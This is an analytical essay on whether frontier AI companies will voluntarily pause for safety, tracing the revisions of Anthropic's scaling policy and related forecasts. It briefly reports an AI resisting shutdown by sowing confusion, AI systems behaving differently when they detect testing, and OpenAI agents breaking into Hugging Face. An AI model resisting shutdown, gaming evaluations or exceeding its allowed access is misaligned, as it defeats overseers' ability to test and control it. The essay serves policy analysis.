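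Shah preferred outside auditors with real access to the companies, or detailed public scorecards. Critics had called Google's first safety framework weak because it never used the word "commit", but he thought it described more accurately what the company would do. On this subject he trusted Google more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Google employs him, so that comparison deserves some caution, but his argument about promises doesn't depend on it. He made that argument while still thinking catastrophic misalignment unlikely.

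### Christiano's agreement with Yudkowsky

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he answered Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He and Yudkowsky largely agreed about how badly institutions might respond.

Christiano doubted that a strong consensus about the danger would form before AI systems posed a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe. Even if one did, he saw a good chance that the world's response would be "totally unproductive". He wrote that it was wishful thinking to respond to a story about doom by saying "we wouldn't let that happen". A policy of not building powerful AI would need international coordination of a kind that had often failed in easier cases. In 2019 he had put the chance that humanity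 would rise to such a challenge at about 50-50, and COVID-19 had since lowered his confidence.

Most of the disagreements were about technology and research. Christiano thought people could learn a lot about alignment from experiments and small failures, even though they would eventually have to get it right on the first critical try. He also expected AI to become useful for safety research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

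On the first point, however, Christiano warned that developers could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures wouldn't force them to solve it. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder", though it affected the scientific one less. Shah had expected in 2019 that developers would correct the causes of failures, whereas Christiano feared that they would be able to learn from failures but would push ahead anyway.

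He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about governments in some respects. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond if an AI developer tried to take over the world. He also thought that winning strict limits on powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was. None of this is a forecast that companies would hold back on their own.

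### The case for responsible scaling policies

In 2023, Christiano and others proposed responsible scaling policies as a way to make restraint more likely. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, credited Christiano with much of the thinking behind the policies and thanked Karnofsky for help in presenting them.

The central argument was that people who disagree about the danger can still accept the same rule. Some think AI is extremely dangerous and want development to stop, while others think it is too early to worry. If a policy's tests are accurate, the first group gets a pause when the danger is real, and the second loses little when it is not.

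METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was following its policy. For the most extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, a company might commit to pausing indefinitely.

METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies, and the companies would gain experience following them. Regulators could later draw on that experience and hire the people who had it. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The passage with that warning is a revision from late October 2023, made after readers worried that METR would seem to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

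METR recognized that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It responded with an early form of the competitor clause, which Campos attacked as an excuse for racing. But under METR's version, a company could continue only if it thought its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Few companies would want to announce this, which might discourage them from misusing the clause but might also encourage them to decide that their work was still safe.

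In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut risk about tenfold. He expected that strong signs of dangerous abilities would appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic rules would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. He also thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing even a 1% risk of extinction was not "responsible".

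One reader found the tenfold figure hard to believe. Christiano replied that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, with export controls on countries that didn't take part. The figure was therefore not an estimate of what companies would achieve by voluntary restraint.

The two also disagreed about the value of a long pause. The reader thought that much of the outcome depends on how hard alignment is, and that a few more years might not change the outcome much. Christiano answered that a world that had stopped a huge industry over safety would be making more than a normal effort, and that the gap between a low and a high effort on safety might be a thousandfold. The reader partly conceded the point but still expected strong regulation to cut risk by a factor of only about 1.25.

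Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that people who asked for a pause rarely said what should end it, whereas a responsible scaling policy would include the conditions for stopping and restarting. Under his plan, companies would first promise to stop when their models reached certain levels of ability, and governments would then make those promises binding. Eventually, a company whose model might be able to take over would have to stop unless it could show that it understood the model well enough to know it was safe.

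Hubinger presented this as one way for things to go well, not as what he expected by default, and he was very worried that it could fail at any step. But he argued that companies might sign up because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and organizations are more willing to give up profits they might make later than profits they are making now.

This is a good reason to expect promises, but it also suggests that companies will be tempted to break them. Once Larkfield has built the powerful model, the sacrifice is immediate, because it has already spent the money and has customers waiting. One reader warned that companies might interpret their policies loosely when it mattered and press ahead with the government's support. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious concern and said he wanted public pressure to help prevent it.

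Karnofsky (2023) was more openly worried in *We're Not Ready*, putting the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and on the current course. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on making AI more capable and on building more of the chips it needs. In that case, a series of pauses and small advances might last for decades.

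Since most people did not share those views, Karnofsky supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise. He was unsure whether a partial pause would help, because a badly designed one might remove the most careful people from AI development while the others raced ahead. He thought regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. He predicted that if the public wanted stronger rules than the companies did, people would treat the companies' policies as a minimum.

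Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader asked how much this explained his preference for scaling policies over an immediate pause. Hubinger worked for Anthropic. These ties are a reason to give less weight to their optimism about what companies would agree to, though they don't make their arguments wrong.

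### When rivals might cooperate

In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that an AI company is more likely to cooperate with competitors on safety if it trusts them to cooperate too and expects large benefits when everyone does. Cooperation is also more likely if the company would lose little by being careful alone, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer badly if nobody cooperated.

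Shah's shared-cost argument concerns only the last of these conditions. Two companies may both fear a disaster and still race because neither trusts the other to slow down.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a newer model in which the outcome depends largely on trust between firms. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, so a pessimist and a moderate could agree about the companies' incentives and still make opposite forecasts. Clark concluded that slowing AI development would require companies to share information about their progress, along with tools for verifying it.

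### The conditions attached to the forecasts

The moderates' hopes mostly depended on gradual progress, visible early failures and later regulation. Shah's 2019 forecast relied on the first two. Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger all thought voluntary policies would need regulation to back them, and their case for the policies also required tests that could detect danger in time.

Early failures help only if people notice them and understand what caused them. Christiano has since described ways this could go wrong. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported on lectures Christiano gave in Toronto that November. He said that if a government tried to shut down a dangerous AI, the AI could create confusion, and ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. He also said that AI systems can recognize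 when someone is testing them. A policy that relies on test results is weaker if the model can behave differently during the test.

By then Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and he sounded much less moderate. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He also expected AI itself to speed up progress, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026).

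Conditions make a forecast harder to refute. Suppose a moderate gives a 90% chance that Larkfield will pause if progress is gradual, a clear failure occurs and regulators are ready to act. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, the chance that all three are met is about 34%, and the chance of a pause by this route is about 31%. The moderate should therefore expect Larkfield not to pause, and the lack of a pause would be little evidence of whether the conditional forecast was right.

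Anyone can test a conditional forecast by looking at the cases in which its conditions were met, unless the conditions are so vague that the forecaster can decide afterward that they were not. Christiano's tenfold estimate has this weakness because it depends on "very good" policies, a phrase that his skeptical reader also found ambiguous. If companies adopted only poor policies, the estimate would not be refuted, and his worry about adoption would prove correct.

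Shah's 90% is easier to test because it was his overall estimate, which already included the chance that progress would be abrupt or that developers would ignore warnings. He also named evidence that could change his mind, including studies of how people had dealt with earlier new technologies and of how AI researchers handle problems now. He said an important crux between him and others was whether the field would deal with problems as they arose. A record of developers patching failures and quickly redeploying the same systems would count directly against his forecast.

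## Which observations would favor one forecast over the other

Anyone who reads the companies' record before the forecasts can make almost any event fit either forecast. The table below therefore lists what each camp should expect for five kinds of conduct. "Stated" marks an expectation a forecaster expressed, and "inferred" marks one that follows from the camp's arguments.

| Conduct | What a pessimist should expect | What a moderate should expect |
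|---|---|---|
| Framework changes | Stated by Campos: companies adopt no ambitious policies unless governments intervene. Inferred: they loosen rules that would slow them down. | Stated by METR, as a realistic hope: more than one developer adopts a reasonably strong policy within months. Inferred: later changes follow new evidence about the danger. |
| Kept commitments | Inferred: companies keep cheap promises and drop or reinterpret expensive ones. | Stated by Shah in 2025: a company can get out of a public promise if it wants to. Inferred: companies still keep many expensive promises. |
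| Release timing | Stated by Yudkowsky: if the leader holds back, others catch up within about two years. Inferred: a rival's launch cuts testing short. | Stated by Shah in 2019: rivals do not race without any thought for safety. Inferred: a serious test failure delays a release by months. |
| Staff departures | Inferred: safety staff leave because commercial work takes priority, and little changes afterward. | Stated by Shah in 2023: companies have a reason to compete on safety for talented researchers. Inferred: departures lead to concessions. |
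| Response to flagged risks | Stated by Soares, mainly about governments: a warning makes people little more cautious. Inferred: developers patch the symptom and carry on. | Stated by Shah in 2019: developers find and correct the cause. Inferred: they accept a delay while they do so. |

The row on departures is mostly inference, so a forecaster could reasonably reject it. The moderates also disagree among themselves about flagged risks. A record of quick patches would count against Shah's forecast but hardly at all against Christiano's, because Christiano feared that developers would push ahead after failures.

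Forecasts published in advance, such as Campos's from 2023, deserve the most weight because anyone can check what they said. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, and Yudkowsky asked people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. Readers of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) then argued about whether Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. One searched for a published prediction and found none, while another remembered him making several such predictions to Anthropic staff in 2024, with 30 or more people in the room. He may well have predicted it, but people who weren't there can't check his wording or his confidence.

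### How much an observation counts

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event favors one view over another. It is the probability of the event if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the second is right.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks the pessimist and the moderate are equally likely to be right, and Larkfield then weakens its safety framework. If the pessimist had given this a 90% chance and the moderate 60%, the odds move to 3 to 2 in the pessimist's favor ($0.9/0.6=1.5$), or a 60% probability that the pessimist is right. The news may be alarming, but it is weak evidence for the pessimist because the moderate also thought it likely.

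If Larkfield's tests revealed a serious danger and it halted training for six months with a rival close behind, that would favor the moderate, who had given this a 40% chance, over the pessimist, who had given it 5%. Even odds would become 8 to 1 for the moderate, or about 89%. If both events happened, the odds would still be better than 5 to 1 for the moderate.

If Larkfield carries on instead, the odds shift toward the pessimist's forecast by a factor of only $0.95/0.6$, or about 1.6. Five such refusals would combine to about 10 to 1 if they were independent. But the same executives may have made all five decisions for the same reasons, and companies copy one another, so the true figure would probably be smaller.

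### Conduct that both camps expect

Much of what companies do is about equally likely under both forecasts. A pessimist also expects some safety spending, since a chatbot that helps criminals or abuses its users is a bad product, and a moderate also expects some corner-cutting. On Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast public events, the combined estimate was 60% that at least one frontier model would be released in 2029 without third-party tests for dangerous capabilities (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*).

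Changes to frameworks are also hard to interpret. Karnofsky, who pushed for Anthropic's 2026 revision, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* criticized the loss of the pause commitment but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow. Yudkowsky counted the same revision as confirmation of his cynicism. Moderates who, like Shah, never much trusted public promises have little reason to change their minds.

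Larkfield could go without a pause either because it installed its safeguards early, which would mean the policy had worked, or because it interpreted every worrying test in its own favor.

### Sharper tests

A long, expensive and voluntary halt while a rival is close behind would strongly favor the moderates' forecast, especially if it lasted long enough for the rival to overtake the company that halted.

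*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) offers a rough scale for how much a company might sacrifice to reduce misalignment risk. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment. In Plan D, a small team with limited computing power does this work inside a mostly uninterested company. If a leading company gave up most of its lead, as in Plan C, that would be strong evidence against the claim that competition overrides caution.

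If a company drops a rule just when the rule would start to constrain it, that would support the pessimists' forecast. If Larkfield removes its pause commitment two years before any of its models comes near the threshold, it may have learned that the rule was badly designed. If it does so a week after a model crosses the threshold, with a launch already scheduled, competition is a much more likely explanation. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's revision but thought breaking the commitments openly and early was better than changing the policy quietly just before a release.

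It can be hard to tell when a rule applies, however. Anthropic reported that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. OpenAI's framework has a similar problem. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts believed the episode may have reached the "critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode reached that level.

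A company can avoid pausing without openly breaking its promise if it never declares that a threshold has been crossed. Its response to an unclear result is therefore a useful test of the two forecasts. If it treats the result as a danger, it must spend money and time on safeguards that may prove unnecessary, which it could avoid by treating the result as harmless.

### Public forecasts of a pause

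Several public forecasting questions have asked whether a company would stop for safety, and the forecasts were mostly low.

The Metaculus question *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do so before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for all three.

Metaculus asked a more demanding question in *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024). To count, a company had to announce before 2026 that it was pausing every training run above some chosen size for safety reasons, though the pause could be of any length. The combined forecast was 5% at one point, later 2.5%, and 0.1% by late 2025. None of the three companies made such an announcement.

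No company announced a stop to all its large training runs by 2025, but this is only weak evidence for the pessimists' forecast, because no moderate had predicted such a stop. If a pessimist had given the announcement a 1% chance and a moderate 4%, its absence would move even odds to only about 1.03 to 1 in the pessimist's favor.

Forecasters also doubted that companies would restrain themselves together. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) was about a shared promise to limit what their models can do. The forecast was 10% at one point but had fallen to 0.5% shortly before the question closed at the end of 2025.

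A question on Manifold, where people bet play money, came closer to the real disagreement. It grew out of an argument between Evan Hubinger and a skeptic of Anthropic's 2023 policy. The skeptic thought the policy's security requirements were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never force it to pause. Hubinger replied that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause.

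The skeptic then created *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, a market on whether those requirements would delay Anthropic's more powerful models by a month or more. The two of them would decide the answer together, and if they disagreed, other people, including Soares, Karnofsky and Christiano, would settle it. The skeptic planned to count it as a "no" if Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that weren't clearly stronger. The market's probability of a delay was 21% at one point and 11% later, with only 29 traders. One commenter thought a token pause of a month or two was fairly likely, but gave only about a 5% chance to a pause long enough to solve the underlying problems.

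Bettors with real money have been only slightly more hopeful. *AIPAUSE*, a contract on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. These terms are so broad that even a brief halt to one experiment might count. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed the contract at 10% in early June 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed it at 13% at another time. Total trading by June was only about $5,000, so the price reflects few people's opinions.

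In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a large survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Some experts who expected this to happen late argued that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action. Some who expected it early saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI already had dangerous capabilities. If governments impose such restrictions, later delays will be weaker evidence of what companies would choose for themselves.

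### What outsiders don't see

Cases collected from the news will overrepresent reckless decisions. Suppose Larkfield and its rivals face ten hard safety decisions in a year and choose caution in six. Outsiders hear about only one of those six, because a canceled experiment produces no product and no angry customers. They hear about three of the four reckless decisions through leaks and lawsuits. The companies appear reckless in three of the four known cases, although they were cautious in most of their decisions.

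The evidence can also make companies look more restrained than they are, because they advertise restraint that makes them look good, and a skipped test that led to no accident may never become public. It is hard to know whether this bias is larger than the opposite one. Choosing cases by a fixed rule, such as including every major release in a given period, removes some of the distortion but can't reveal a training run that a company quietly abandoned. The Kalshi contract could also miss a quiet pause because it relies on The New York Times to verify one.

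The definition of a frontier developer introduces a further bias. A company that stopped for two years would probably no longer have one of the most capable models, so it would drop out of the group whose conduct people study. That group is therefore partly selected for companies that kept going.

### Conduct at the brink

A pessimist can accept all the evidence of restraint so far and still argue that it reveals little about the most important decision, whether to hold back when superhuman AI is close. Today, a company that delays a model by three months loses customers and revenue. Close to superhuman AI, its leaders might think that a delay would give a rival control of the most powerful technology ever built. In Gan's model, nearly all the pressure to race comes from the prize for arriving first, so restraint shown while that prize is small may not last once it is much larger.

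After Anthropic's revision, Yudkowsky told people to "tally only how things *end up*" and to ignore promises that no one had yet had to keep. This is sensible advice about promises, but applying it to all evidence would mean waiting to compare the forecasts until the result could no longer help anyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano similarly complained that Yudkowsky's technical predictions seemed to apply only "at some later point", which made their track record impossible to assess.

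The reply also weakens the pessimists' own evidence. If companies' present conduct isn't evidence of how they would act at the brink, then the promises they break in 2026 are no more informative than the ones they keep. A moderate can also answer that the danger would be more obvious by then, as well as the prize.

A reasonable position lies between these extremes. Take the earlier illustration, in which a long halt made it 89% likely that the moderate was right about Larkfield. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Larkfield would behave at the brink as it does now, and that otherwise it is equally likely to race or hold back. The chance that it would hold back at the brink is then $0.5\times0.89+0.5\times0.5$, or about 69%. The odds fall from 8 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1, so the halt is still real evidence that Larkfield would hold back at the brink.

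Research on forecasting gives the pessimists' reply some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. The figure doesn't apply directly to pessimists and moderates, because the study compared different groups, but it shows that a near-term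 event may do little to settle a disagreement about AI risk.

It is also unclear whether the camp with better short-term predictions deserves more trust about the long term. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and skilled forecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no significant correlation between their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risks. Those questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy, which are very different from how a company's leaders behave under pressure.

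The pessimists' reply gets weaker as AI improves, because the companies' decisions become more like the one they would face at the brink. How a developer treats a model that can break into other companies' computers is better evidence of what it would do at that point than how it treated a chatbot in 2023.

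## How safety frameworks were written and rewritten

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Only the first four contained a general pause commitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also loosened their frameworks in 2025, though they had promised less to begin with.

### From a test to a pause

Anthropic (2023) set out the procedure in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models in use at the time. ASL-3 was for a model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level had its own protections, some of which Anthropic had to have in place before training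 a model and others before anyone used it.

Suppose Larkfield adopts the same policy.

1. Testing. Larkfield tests its models every three months, and also whenever "effective compute" has grown fourfold. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.) Its staff choose many of the tests and decide how hard to push the model to reveal what it can do.
2. Crossing a threshold. A test comes back positive. If the protections for the next level are ready, Larkfield switches them on and continues. If they aren't, it pauses training and investigates. It may decide that the test was too cautious, in which case it writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes.
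3. Judging the safeguards. If the danger is real, Larkfield needs the protections before it can go on, and someone has to decide whether they are good enough.
4. Pausing. Training stays stopped until they are. If the model has already gone past the next level, Larkfield locks down the weights and its executives consider deleting them.

Anthropic built a margin for error into its tests, designing them to give a positive result when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model only just passed as safe, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, to about two-thirds of the danger level. This margin works only if the company knows roughly where the danger begins. In 2024 Anthropic admitted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026), that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

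Every step requires judgment, mostly by the company's own leaders. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board before going ahead but did not need its approval.

By then Anthropic had also added a step before a pause. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the same two people could approve temporary measures that gave equal assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic would withdraw a model or delete its weights only if no such measure was sufficient, which it expected to be rare. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place.

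### Anthropic's first promise

If its models became too capable for its protections, Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The company also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

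Version 1.0 gave Anthropic very little room to use its rivals to justify weaker protections. A footnote allowed it to relax protections if society's defenses improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but other companies' language models did not count as a reason. Anthropic wrote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

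The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments, and it would explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

The document also let Anthropic's board approve amendments to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental, but it had kept the power to rewrite the conditions under which it promised to pause. People later disagreed bitterly about what such a promise was worth.

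### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, from October 2024, made one part of the policy stricter. Version 1.0 had required stronger safeguards when a test came back positive, but now Anthropic had to apply them unless it could make the case that a model was safely short of the threshold. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make that case. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, so the rule had led it to spend money on protections against a danger it hadn't proved.

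Other parts became looser. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the old deadline led to rushed work. Early signs of self-copying would no longer automatically require ASL-3 protections, only more testing. A much broader clause about competitors replaced the emergency exception.

Under this clause, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger. It would still have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the part it caused, and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate. The 2023 footnote had rejected this kind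 of reasoning. As GovAI pointed out, the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, even though Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also split the threshold for automating AI research in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically, fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so this would mean growth of $35^2$, or roughly 1,000-fold,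 in a year.

In the same version, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The promise was meant to ensure that the company never reached one level without knowing how to recognize the next. Anthropic now promised only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It explained that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. That is plausible, but the change came less than two months before the company first applied ASL-3 protections.

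### Eight days before the safeguards

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic turned on those protections. Its only substantive change was to the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.

Earlier versions had required Anthropic to protect model weights from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, and defined the term to include anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

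Anthropic gave two reasons for relaxing the rule. It was worried that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make biological or chemical weapons, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals) than through theft. It also said that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. Both reasons are reasonable, but they were just as true when Anthropic wrote the stricter rule, and the timing suggests that the approaching deadline contributed to the change.

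Karnofsky's account supports this suspicion in part. Some people at Anthropic had thought the standard required protection against technically skilled employees with authorized access, which Karnofsky wrote would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. To them, version 2.2 removed a requirement that Anthropic was about to miss. Others had always thought the standard was lower, so they saw the new version as a clarification. The change was narrow, but it is probably the clearest case in the policy's history of Anthropic loosening a rule just before it would have taken effect.

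### The end of the general pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company explained that it had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the new version, it separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

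The old policy required security against theft by states once a model reached AI R&D-5. Version 3.0 lists that standard only among its recommendations. At a similar level of ability, Anthropic itself promised to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all important AI development, examine its models for signs of misalignment, and publish what it found. None of these promises requires it to pause. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, it promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections. GovAI noted that Anthropic had lowered no existing safeguard, but that it was unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet these smaller promises.

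In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure requirements. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones, estimating the overall danger and explaining why the benefits justify it. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but describes them as "not hard commitments".

One of the new rules addresses the temptation to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must use the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, whereas previously Anthropic only had to tell them of such decisions.

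Version 3.0 also removed AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds for automating research. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. The case is less like the insider rule than it first appears, because crossing AI R&D-4 would not have forced a pause, though crossing the higher threshold might have. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had published a report on much the same subject on the day of the announcement.

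### Appendix A, line by line

Some promises to delay survive in an appendix about competitors. It describes three situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has built a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This requirement lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. In the third case, a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost or less. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

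Suppose Larkfield has adopted this appendix and has just built a highly capable model. If its nearest rival is a year behind, Larkfield has to hold back until it can show the model is safe. If three rivals are close behind and all of them are careful, it has to hold back until it is as careful as they are. But neither promise applies if two of them are careful and the third is not, or if Larkfield can't find out how careful the third one is.

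Anthropic therefore makes no promise about a close race with a less careful rival, where the race models predict the greatest pressure to cut corners. It also judges for itself whether the evidence is "clear" or "strong", and warned that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in.

Both promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The promises would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a new plague.

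### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Readers had asked whether the company could still pause outside the situations in the appendix, and Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1, from April 2, that it could. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make models safer even in other cases. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and it permits a pause without requiring one.

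Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight a little. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It now covers weapons about as deadly as COVID-19, whereas previously they had to be far worse. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace one of the few hundred top specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Previously, it was enough for the model to give such a team significant help.

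Version 3.4, from July 8, changed how Anthropic measures whether AI has sped up AI research. In a simplified example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so twice the normal rate of progress would be $9\times 9=81$-fold growth. If a chip shortage would have cut growth to threefold, but research by AI systems restores it to ninefold, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it. Under version 3.4 this would not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend would probably continue and not accelerate, and that it had always meant the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

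That may be so, but the same threshold defines "highly capable", so making it stricter also delays when the promises in Appendix A begin to apply. Anthropic kept an alternative test, which a model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Version 3.4 also stopped requiring that all regular staff see complete Risk Reports. At least 200 employees must see the complete reports, and the others get a version with minor cuts.

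### The reasons Anthropic gave

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it described three problems with the old policy. First, tests often left a model in a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies ended there were stronger models. Second, the American political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections required at higher levels were beyond what a single company could manage. A study by RAND, a research organization, had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

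Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they were easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

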